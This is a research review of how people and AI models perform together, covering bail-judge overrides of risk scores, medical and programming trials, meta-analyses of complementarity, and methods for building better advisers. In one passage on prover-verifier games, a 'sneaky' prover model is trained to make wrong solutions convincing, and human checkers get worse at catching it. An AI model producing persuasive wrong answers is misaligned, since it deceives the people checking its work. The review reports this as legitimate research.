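In many US courts, an algorithm predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. The judge sees the score and a recommendation, then decides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 such cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The algorithm recommended detention for the riskiest 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 54% of those recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% of all recommendations. Some overrides of release recommendations were cases in which the judge set bail and the defendant did not pay it.

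Comparing a judge with an algorithm is difficult because a strict judge will see less misconduct just by releasing fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. To do this, they had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everybody below a given risk score, so those judges' cases show roughly how all defendants below that score would behave. They estimated the rest by statistical extrapolation.

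The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better if they had chosen their overrides by flipping a coin.

The best judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug problems and financial resources, while the less accurate judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. These less accurate judges also gave too much weight to weak signs of risk, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on release was arrested for a serious violent offence, they became more likely to detain unrelated low-risk defendants.

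The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best tenth reliably, which makes it hard to let only those judges override the algorithm and require the rest to follow it. Years of experience don't help identify them either, since the two groups had similar experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Judges may also find it hard to learn from their mistakes. A judge who detains somebody against the algorithm's advice never finds out whether that person would have caused trouble if released. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) of the same problem in medicine, where a doctor who decides against a biopsy does not learn what it would have found. In some situations in the model, even a perfectly rational doctor never discovers how good the machine is and keeps overruling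 it indefinitely.

### When the person has a different goal

The law allows bail judges in that city to consider only the risk of misconduct, so it is fair to score them on it. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only certain kinds of misconduct or looked at particular groups of defendants. In other settings, an override that looks like a mistake can reflect a goal the algorithm does not account for.

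Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that the scores influenced judges. Offenders who just qualified for an alternative to prison were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those who just missed qualifying, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges gave an alternative to fewer than half of the offenders for whom the tool recommended one. Overall imprisonment of nonviolent offenders did not change, and the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

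Age explains much of this. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The scores raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. According to a simulation, full compliance would have raised it by 15 points. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), concludes that strict adherence would have reduced imprisonment overall but led to longer sentences for the young.

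Whether the judges were wrong to depart from the scores therefore depends on what sentencing is for. If reoffending is the only measure, a lenient sentence for a high-risk 19-year-old counts as an error whenever the person reoffends, even if the judge foresaw the risk and thought the sentence fair. But having another goal does not justify every override. In the courts where the scores had the most influence, judges were more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to black defendants with the same scores.

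People also consider who will get the blame. A judge who releases somebody against a recommendation risks blame if that person commits a crime, while a recommendation to release offers the judge some protection. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. The result fits the idea that recommendations change how much blame a judge risks by making a particular decision.

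In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova and colleagues found that just before a competitive election, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their adherence returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so electoral pressure raised adherence without making the decisions noticeably more accurate.

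### Entrepreneurs who chose different suggestions

The formula at the start of this section has one recommendation per case, but a language model often gives several at once, and the person has to choose among them. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied this with 640 small business owners in Kenya in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. The treatment group had unlimited access through WhatsApp to a business assistant based on GPT-4, which answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The control group received business training guides, which owners rarely use.

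On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenues and profits, but its effect depended on how well the businesses had been doing beforehand. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the weaker half did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while the stronger half may have gained more than 15%.

Otis and colleagues looked for the cause in the conversations and in what the owners later said they had changed. Stronger and weaker performers asked similar questions, received similar suggestions and were about equally likely to act on them, but they differed in which of the nearly two dozen suggestions they chose. Weaker performers were especially likely to take generic advice to cut prices and spend on advertising, which loses money if the business does not need it. Stronger performers chose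 changes that suited their circumstances, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* attributes the losses to weaker performers' lack of judgement. That is plausible, but the analysis of the conversations was exploratory. Another possible explanation is that struggling businesses have less money to spend on a new product or a generator, so a price cut may be the only suggestion their owners can afford to try. Better judgement would not help those owners much, but an assistant that asked about cash before recommending a price cut might.

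## When people and models together beat either alone

It is hard for people to choose well among a model's recommendations, as the radiologists and bail judges showed. When they do, the person and the model together can do better than either alone. About 160 experiments have measured how well the person, the model and the two together perform, so we can estimate how often this happens and what it depends on.

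### The average of 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They started with 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers described 106 experiments, many of which tested several versions of a task or of the advice, which gave 370 results, called effect sizes.

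Some experiments counted correct answers, while others measured errors in an estimate or rated the quality of a text. To put them all on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g:

g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) ÷ standard deviation × correction for small samples

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary between participants. The correction lowers g by about 4% when each group has ten people and makes almost no difference when each has a hundred. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

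On average in these experiments, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so they fell short of complementarity. Uplift was common, and on average the pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64, interval 0.53 to 0.74). If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the pair is about 2 points below the better of the two and 6 points above people alone.

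| | Effect sizes | Together, compared with the better of the two | Together, compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 |
| Deciding (choosing an option or giving a number) | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 |
| Creating (open-ended work) | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| AI stronger than people | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| People stronger than the AI | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The gain of 0.19 for creative tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between creative and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts, such as filling in the details of a picture, which a person can hand over to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision instead of dividing the work.

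The last two rows of the table show that a stronger AI gives people more uplift but makes complementarity less likely. One of the pooled studies illustrates this with two tasks that had the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. In the first task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which closed 78% of the gap between them and the AI but left them below its score. In the second, classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, well above what either achieved alone.

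There was probably room in both tasks for people and the model together to beat either alone. If their errors were unrelated, at least one of them was right on about 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds. People using the model got most of the way to that limit on the birds but ended up 19 points below it on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

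Part of the pattern also arises because a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. People who ignore the AI completely still match the better of the two if they are the stronger partner, but if the AI is stronger, they fall short by the full difference between its performance and theirs. So even people who judged advice equally well in both situations would look worse when the AI was stronger.

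### Variation behind the average

The results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular job, and almost none of the variation was due to chance. The variance that Vaccaro and colleagues report implies that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, a person and a model together beat either alone in about 42% of cases. The share was similar in a simple count of 315 results from decision tasks scored by accuracy, where the pair did better than either alone in 44%.

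The comparison is also demanding because Vaccaro and colleagues identified whether the person or the model was better after seeing the results, while an organisation often has to choose before it knows. Choosing afterwards also favours whichever was lucky in that experiment, which makes the standard slightly too high when the two perform similarly.

Most of the systems were unlike a current chatbot. Only 9% of the results came from open-ended tasks. In 65 of the 370 results, researchers made up the AI's answers instead of using a working AI. Many of the participants were crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. The analysis also leaves out any task that the person or the AI could not do alone, although a partnership might be especially useful for such tasks.

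Nature Human Behaviour published the referees' objections and the replies in its *Peer Review Information*. One referee argued that average accuracy was the wrong measure for bail decisions or radiology. Hospitals and courts keep people involved because they worry about rare, serious errors. In software, even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a system. In an invented example, a model makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, 5 of them disastrous. When a person checks the model's answers, the pair makes 40 errors, only 1 of them disastrous. The pair is less accurate, at 96% against 98%, but is the better choice if a disastrous error is more than six times as bad as an ordinary one.

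In their reply, the researchers agreed that this was important and added a passage recommending measures that weight errors by how serious they are. They did not reanalyse the experiments with such measures, so their results neither support nor refute the referee's view that people prevent the worst errors. People can also introduce rare, serious errors.

Another referee objected to using the name "weak synergy" when people and models together do better than people alone, because the name would also fit people using Google or Word. The researchers changed it to "human augmentation", which this report calls uplift.

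### When different errors help

If a person and a model always make the same mistakes, combining them cannot help. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out how different the mistakes have to be, and how close in skill the person and the model have to be, for the combination to beat either alone.

Steyvers and colleagues had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition programs sorted the same 4,800 pictures. A statistical model then combined the answers of two people, two programs, or one person and one program. The researchers use "complementarity" to mean that a mixed pair beats both a pair of people and a pair of programs, which is not the sense used here. Any second opinion may help, so this test is useful for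 checking whether it should come from a person.

In their model, each judge gives every possible label a score, and the correct label tends to get a higher one. A judge's skill is the typical size of that advantage, compared with the random variation in the scores. For two equally skilled judges,

combined skill = individual skill × √(2 ÷ (1 + correlation))

where the correlation describes how far the two judges' scores rise and fall together. It was about 0.7 for two people and similar for two programs, but only about 0.4 for a person and a program. A second judge of the same kind therefore adds about 8% to the combined skill, and one of the other kind adds about 20%.

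This advantage shrinks quickly if one partner is much weaker. At a correlation of 0.4, a partner with half the other's skill adds less than 1%. Steyvers and colleagues predicted where mixed pairs would win using correlations of 0.33 for a person and a program and 0.71 for two programs. With those values, their formula implies that a person needs at least 72% of a program's skill to be a better partner for it than another program would be. Consistent with this, mixed pairs won in their 320 comparisons only when the person and the program were fairly close in accuracy.

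Confidence also helps show which partner to believe. On the most distorted pictures, mixed pairs were right 74.8% of the time when the statistical model used both partners' confidence and corrected for their typical mistakes, compared with 63.6% when it used only their two answers. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the method to language models, deriving the model's confidence from how predictable each possible answer is as text.

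Nobody in the picture experiment saw a program's answer before giving their own. The results show how much useful information a person and a program have between them, but a person who has to combine it in their head may use much less of it.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Even perfect reasoning about the two opinions may not be enough. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) considers judges who give a probability for a yes-or-no question and are calibrated. If a calibrated doctor gives each patient in a group a 75% chance of being ill, 75% of the group are ill. A rule then turns the judges' probabilities into a single yes or no, for example by averaging them or by following whoever is more confident.

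According to the theorem, any fixed rule will sometimes do worse than every judge alone unless it, in effect, always follows the same judge. The rule can depart from that judge only when another judge is completely certain.

The proof's construction gives a small example in which a doctor and a model each assess the same 32 patients, 6 of whom are ill.

| Patients | Truth | Doctor | Model | Average |
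|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ill | 75% | 20% | 47.5% |
| 1 | Healthy | 75% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 12 | Healthy | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | Ill | 20% | 75% | 47.5% |
| 1 | Healthy | 0% | 75% | 37.5% |
| 12 | Healthy | 20% | 0% | 10% |

The doctor and the model are both calibrated. The doctor gives a 75% chance of illness to four patients, three of whom are ill, and a 20% chance to fifteen, three of whom are ill. The model's estimates have the same breakdown. Each alone is right about 28 patients. The average of their estimates never exceeds 50% for any patient, so it misses all six who are ill and is right about only 26.

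The example also shows why cases where the model is certain are an exception. If the doctor decides every case except those where the model's estimate is 0%, the pair gets 29 right, because using the model's answer in those cases corrects the doctor's one false alarm. Peng and colleagues compare this to tennis, where an automatic system makes only the line calls it is certain about.

Someone with records of past patients could do better still. They would notice that the patient is always ill when one opinion is 75% and the other 20%, and a rule based on this gets all 32 right. Calibration measures only how often each judge is right at a given level of confidence, but a rule for combining their opinions has to be based on how often each is right when the other disagrees.

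For any rule that sometimes overrules the doctor, the proof constructs a set of patients for whom doing so is always a mistake, while keeping both judges calibrated. It does the same for the model, then mixes the two sets to produce a case in which the rule gets fewer answers right than either judge. The theorem shows that a bad case always exists, but not that it is common, and averaging often works well when the judges' errors are independent. The result also covers only yes-or-no questions scored by the number of correct answers.

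### Dividing the work

A model can learn from records which cases a person is likely to handle better. In one of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, Hemmer and colleagues (2023) trained a model to classify images and also to predict how people would classify them. The model classified an image itself when its own confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted for a person, and it passed the rest to people, who did not have to judge any advice. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the model alone.

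In another experiment, physical therapists corrected the program's analysis of each patient before it made its assessment. Together they were 93% accurate, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the program alone. But in a third, AI-written summaries that people edited scored 5.5 out of 7, lower than the 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves. Of the 106 experiments, only these three had a fixed division of labour, and their average gain over the better of the person or the AI alone (g = 0.22) could easily be due to chance.

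### The evidence since chatbots

An update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The October 2026 version has 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

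The results are strikingly similar to the earlier ones, given how much the technology had changed. But the result for complementarity is based on only 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, because only about one experiment in eight tested the AI alone. Removing outliers reduces the shortfall to −0.20. The difference between −0.35 and the earlier −0.23 is not good evidence of a decline, since the intervals overlap and the tasks were different. In the update, experiments that divided the work tended to have better results, but they may also have differed in other ways.

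The agents could have introduced errors. A model from another developer checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers also made similar small checks. A more important limitation is that the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the AI systems in it were probably out of date when it was published.

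### Trials in medicine

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the best-known trial of doctors with a language model, by Goh and colleagues (2024). Fifty doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases, either with GPT-4 and their usual resources or with those resources alone. A scoring guide gave credit for the diagnosis, the reasoning behind it and the choice of next steps. Doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

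The doctors therefore recovered about an eighth of the gap. GPT-4 alone would have scored much higher than the doctors did with its help. However, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial with the same model, in which doctors received the case information in stages, found a modest improvement in decisions about patient care.

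The ALLIANCE trial tested Prof. Valmed, a language-model system certified in Europe for medical use. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 doctors at seven institutions in Germany and Norway each diagnosed three rare rheumatic diseases from case reports. About a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists. The control group could use any resource except language models.

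| | First diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis among up to three | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors with usual resources | 35.0% | 39.2% | 206 seconds |
| Doctors with Prof. Valmed | 33.3% | 49.2% | 94 seconds |
| Prof. Valmed alone | 33.3% | 47.6% | – |

Neither difference in accuracy between the two groups of doctors was statistically significant. On the first diagnosis, the software was no better than the doctors, so they did not lose the benefit of a much better model, as the doctors in Goh and colleagues' trial did. The software saved them more than half of their time, a benefit that a comparison of accuracy does not measure.

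Doctors in the Prof. Valmed group gave a diagnosis before and after consulting the software, and their accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3%. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that the control group improved about as much, from 23.3% to 35.0%, by looking things up in the usual way. Without the control group, the software would have appeared to improve accuracy substantially. Doctors who used it also became more confident than their results justified: their average confidence was 57%, while their accuracy was 33%.

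A similar trial had a very different result. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed three written cases, with or without ChatGPT-4o. Students with the model got the main diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. They also did slightly better than ChatGPT-4o alone, which makes this an example of complementarity. With only three cases, though, that lead may not carry over to other patients.

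The students without AI were about as accurate as the ALLIANCE trial's doctors without it, so a lower starting point does not explain the students' much larger gain. A more likely reason is that ChatGPT-4o was better at the students' cases than Prof. Valmed was at the doctors' cases. Whether AI helps doctors therefore has no single answer. The format of the advice can matter too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, neither a standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses clearly improved doctors' accuracy, but the effect differed considerably between formats.

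Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten suitable peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. In the two that scored diagnosis and treatment together, clinicians using a model did 4.9 percentage points better than clinicians alone. But they estimate that a new study's result could fall anywhere from 32 points worse to 41 points better. In the studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always do better than the model by itself.

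### A trial with programmers

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well. It randomly decided for each of 246 tasks whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use it. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

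METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published an update in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some programmers had declined to take part or had held back tasks to avoid working without AI. The data may have been missing the tasks on which AI helped most.

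Neither experiment had a condition in which AI did the tasks alone, so they measure how AI changes people's speed but not whether people and AI together do better than either alone. The update also shows that once people depend on a tool, it becomes harder to measure how they perform without it.

### Whether people add less as models improve

A better model makes fewer errors for a person to correct and gives more correct answers that the person might replace with wrong ones. In the running example, the person alone is right in 62% of the cases where the model is right and 42% of those where it is wrong. Suppose the person is very selective, rejecting 80% of wrong recommendations and only 5% of correct ones. The table keeps these rates fixed and changes only the model's accuracy.

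| Model alone | Errors the person corrects, per 100 cases | Errors the person introduces, per 100 cases | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.7 | 1.5 | 85.2% |
| 90% | 3.4 | 1.7 | 91.7% |
| 95% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 94.9% |
| 98% | 0.7 | 1.9 | 96.8% |

Once the model is right more than about 94.6% of the time, the same careful person makes the results worse. To keep helping as the model improves, they would have to reject fewer of its correct recommendations. The calculation assumes that the person can correct the model's remaining errors as easily as the earlier ones. The remaining errors could be harder to correct if only the most difficult cases are left, or easier if the model fails in odd ways that a person notices at once.

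The published experiments do not settle whether this is happening. In the first analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, the performance of people and models together, relative to the better of the two alone, improved from −0.56 in experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 in those from 2023. The figure of −0.35 in the later analysis suggests the opposite. But the tasks, participants and AI systems all changed from year to year, so neither result isolates the effect of a better model.

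Researchers could test this directly by giving similar people the same tasks with increasingly capable models. They would measure how well people and each model perform alone and together, and how often people reject right and wrong advice. They should also test pairs of models, because even when a person improves on a model's results, a second model might improve them more. If a person and a model together beat the model alone by less with each new model, people would be contributing less to those tasks.

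The result would also depend on what information the test gave people. Most of the medical trials gave the doctor and the model the same written case, which removes much of the doctor's advantage. If the packers at Alibaba had been tested with only the order form, they would have appeared to add nothing.

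## Building a model to advise well

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) point out in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* that designers of algorithms often focus on predicting outcomes and do not model how people's decisions will change in response. They find this especially worrying because algorithmic assistants have repeatedly failed to improve human decisions. Developers can instead try to build a good adviser, and several experiments suggest that this works.

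### Changing the recommendation

The packers at Alibaba, who fitted soft items into smaller boxes than their program recommended, also sometimes used larger ones. An order with many items or awkward shapes might fit into the recommended box in only one arrangement. Some workers then gave up and fetched a larger box, which took time.

In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) distinguish cases where workers depart from a program's advice because they have better information from cases where they cannot carry out a complicated instruction exactly, or would rather not. Workers departed from the advice for 5.8% of all packages.

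Sun and colleagues built a new program that predicts which orders will make workers switch to a larger box, and recommends a larger box for those orders from the start. They tested it in a two-week randomised trial in 2018, with 757 workers and 782,360 packages. For packages where the program predicted a switch, workers took a larger box than recommended 23.8% of the time, compared with 29.5% under the old program, a relative fall of 19.3%. Average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%.

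The fall in switching is by itself weak evidence that the new advice helped, because a program can always raise adherence by recommending what people would do anyway. The shorter packing times are better evidence. But about 70% of these packages had not needed a larger box under the old program, so the new one probably used more cardboard than necessary on many orders. Miller (2020) reports in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* that the time saved is worth more than the extra material, and that the new program could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

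In a longer task, people also have to fit the advice into everything else they do. *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2025) presents a method that gives workers one short tip instead of a complete plan. The paper tests the method in a computer game where the player runs a kitchen and has to serve four burgers as quickly as possible. The player assigns chopping, cooking and plating to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, who work at different speeds. In the harder version, the chef leaves after two rounds.

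The method works as follows:

1. Bastani and colleagues record how people play without tips.
2. A program learns to play almost perfectly, which gives an estimate of how good each action is in each situation.
3. For every candidate tip, the method goes through the recorded games, replaces the player's action wherever the tip applies, and adds up the estimated improvement.
4. It drops tips that rarely apply or that often contradict the near-perfect program, and picks the one with the largest improvement.

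The quantity in the third step is

estimated gain from a tip = average per game of the sum of (value of the tip's action − value of the player's own action)

These values assume near-perfect play after the tip, the same assumption that makes engine moves hard for weak chess players to follow up. The formula therefore does not ensure that people can use the tip. Bastani and colleagues dealt with this by considering only tips short and concrete enough to put into practice, then testing the selected tip on people.

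Bastani and colleagues had 1,011 people play the version in which the chef leaves. The method's tip was that the server should cook twice. This makes sense even though the server takes 12 steps to cook a burger and the sous-chef takes 8, because a sous-chef who cooked all four burgers would spend 32 steps on cooking alone, and a perfect game takes only 34. Other groups saw no tip, a tip that experienced players had chosen (the server should cook once), or a tip from a simpler algorithm that looked for actions common in perfect games (the sous-chef should plate twice).

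In the last round, 19% of players who saw the method's tip played a perfect game, compared with less than 1% in each of the other groups. The plating tip is also part of perfect play, but players who received it did worse than those with no tip, apparently because they could not work out the rest of the strategy from it. The tip from experienced players was wrong but closer to what players would have done anyway, and they followed it more often than the method's tip.

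In a follow-up experiment with 1,496 people, Bastani and colleagues tried to get more players to follow the good tip. Paying players to follow it for two rounds raised adherence by 18% in the last round, after the payments had stopped, but shortened the game by only 0.4 steps. Paying them and telling them that high performers had followed the tip raised adherence by 13% and had almost no effect on the result. A player gains little by letting the server cook twice if the rest of the plan stays the same.

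### Choosing when to speak

An adviser can also help by staying silent when the person is doing well. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds this option to the adherence model of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet. When the adviser is silent, the person acts from habit. The paper also subtracts a penalty from the adviser's reward for each piece of advice. It proves that the best adviser then speaks only if advising from that point on could raise the total reward by at least the penalty, compared with staying silent until the end.

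For a single decision, the calculation is simple. If the advice is to do something the person would not otherwise have done,

expected gain from speaking = chance that the person follows the advice × improvement if they do

With a penalty of 0.3 points for giving advice, advice that would gain 1 point is worth giving to somebody who follows it 70% of the time, but not to somebody who follows it 20% of the time. An expert may not need it either, because the improvement would be small. Someone who finds the penalty hard to quantify can instead set a limit, such as three pieces of advice per game, and the method works out the best moments to give them.

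Chen and colleagues tested the adviser in a game in which a bird crosses a grid, collecting stars and avoiding walls. One simulated player went for the nearest stars, and another concentrated on avoiding walls. With a penalty of 0.3 stars, the adviser rarely advised the star collector in the first part of the course, which had plenty of stars and hardly any walls. It rarely advised the wall avoider in the middle part, which had little except walls.

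The simulated players followed most kinds of advice 90% of the time, however much of it they received. Real people may stop listening to an adviser who interrupts too often, which would be a strong reason to stay silent. This test could not measure that effect, so the size of the penalty for interrupting is still a guess.

### Training on the result after the person acts

Developers can account for the person while training the model, instead of adjusting a finished model's advice. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) considers someone who either accepts the model's recommendation or solves the case alone. That person can do better with a slightly less accurate model if they can predict when it will be right.

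Suppose that a person alone is right 80% of the time. One model is right in 85% of cases, but gives no sign of which cases are doubtful, so the person does best to accept everything and gets 85% right. Another model is right in 98% of 60 easy cases and 55% of 40 hard ones, and marks the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is only 80.8%. But if the person accepts its answers to the easy cases and solves the hard ones alone,

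result = 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 80% = 90.8%

The advantage depends on the person being good at the cases that are hard for the model. If the person gets less than about 65% of those right, the more accurate model is the better choice.

The 2020 paper describes models trained to maximise the team's expected result, given the person's skill and the cost of mistakes. This training improved the expected result on several real datasets. However, the calculations assume that the person uses the model sensibly, and the radiologists and judges described earlier often did not.

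Developers usually train chatbots on ratings of single replies, which favours answering at once over asking a question. But a reply can look good and still do little to help the user as the conversation continues. CollabLLM, a training method that Wu, Galley and colleagues published in 2025, scores each possible reply by having a simulated user continue the conversation for a few turns. The score combines the quality of the finished work, the user's effort and how well the model engaged them, and the model learns to give higher-scoring replies.

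In tests with simulated users, CollabLLM improved task performance by an average of 18.5% over the baselines. In a trial with 201 people, it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. The human trial is the more important evidence, since simulated users predicted human results poorly in the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues. A model trained with simulated users may learn to suit the simulation, for example by asking for details a real person would not know.

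### Answers that people can check

People would reject wrong advice more reliably if they could check it. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much weaker model could check. The weaker model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The stronger model, the prover, is rewarded for convincing the verifier, either of correct solutions when it plays a "helpful" role or of wrong ones when it plays a "sneaky" role. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones, and the game repeats.

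As training went on, people with limited time to check the solutions became better at judging the helpful prover's work. This suggests that a weak model can stand in for a hurried human reader during training. But people also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, so the same training also produced a model that was good at making wrong answers look right.

The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the answer right. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on whether the model or a person acts on the answer. In the running example, a model that is right 90% of the time gives an advised performance of 81.0% if the person accepts 70% of its advice, whether right or wrong. Suppose a checkable version is right only 85% of the time, but the person now accepts 95% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If the person's own accuracy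 stays at 62% where the model is right and 42% where it is wrong, advised performance rises to 88.4%. The checkable version is therefore the better adviser, although the original would still be the better agent because it is right more often.

### Teaching

Someone who can check an answer may still need the model for the next problem. A teacher tries to improve how well the person works alone, which could make expert advice easier to follow up.

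In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach strong chess players ideas from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for patterns of activity inside its network that distinguished the sequences of moves it preferred from worse ones. To test whether an idea could be taught at all, they checked whether a weaker version of the program could learn it from examples. They kept the patterns that passed this test and seemed new compared with human games.

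Four grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and all four did better on a new set of positions. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so practice or easier positions could explain some of the improvement.

The kitchen experiment gives stronger evidence, because Bastani and colleagues assigned the tips at random. Players who learned that the server should cook twice also began to use other parts of perfect play that they hadn't been told about, such as having the server chop once. Players who received the tip about plating mostly learned only that. A tip can therefore teach more than it states if it changes the part of the task that the rest depends on.

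### Models that advise other models

Human trials are slow, and participants learn, tire and disagree with each other during them. When one model advises another, researchers can repeat the same task with and without advice and read everything the two models exchanged.

In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to advise larger commercial ones, which they left unchanged. The adviser writes several pieces of advice for a task, the larger model attempts the task with each, and the adviser learns to write more advice like the pieces that led to good results. For tax returns, the larger model makes a first attempt, then revises it after reading the adviser's comments.

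| Task | No adviser | Untrained adviser | Trained adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax returns: correct | 64.8% | 52.0% | 76.8% |
| Translation from Kalamang: similarity to the correct text (human expert: 51.6) | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Programming: tasks solved | 61.2% | 52.6% | 61.2% |
| Programming: average steps taken | 19.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 |

The untrained adviser made the tax results almost 13 percentage points worse than no advice, and the trained one made them 12 points better. The tax test had only 25 cases, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The trained adviser also raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2, a stronger model it had never worked with, from 67.2% to 85.6%.

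Some of these gains may come from the adviser learning the subject rather than learning to advise. In translating Kalamang, a language with very little text for models to learn from, the adviser's help raised GPT-4o mini's score by 12.7 points but raised GPT-5's by only 1.6, and GPT-5 already translated it much better. In ordinary mathematics, where the larger model already knew at least as much as the adviser, training produced no significant gain. These results fit Amin and colleagues' argument that the value of advice depends on what it adds to what the other party already knows.

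The programming results are better evidence of skill in advising. The untrained adviser made the other model faster but less successful. Training the adviser eliminated the drop in success and kept nearly all of the extra speed. The adviser had learned to give immediately relevant advice, such as how to search the files efficiently.

Sowietzki and colleagues had a cheap Gemini model do the work and a stronger model advise it, at most four times per task. They left both models unchanged and trained only a small controller, ARIA, to decide when to consult the stronger one. ARIA considered how far the task had progressed, whether the latest output contained an error, and whether the cheap model had already received advice. Training rewarded ARIA when a task succeeded and penalized it for each consultation.

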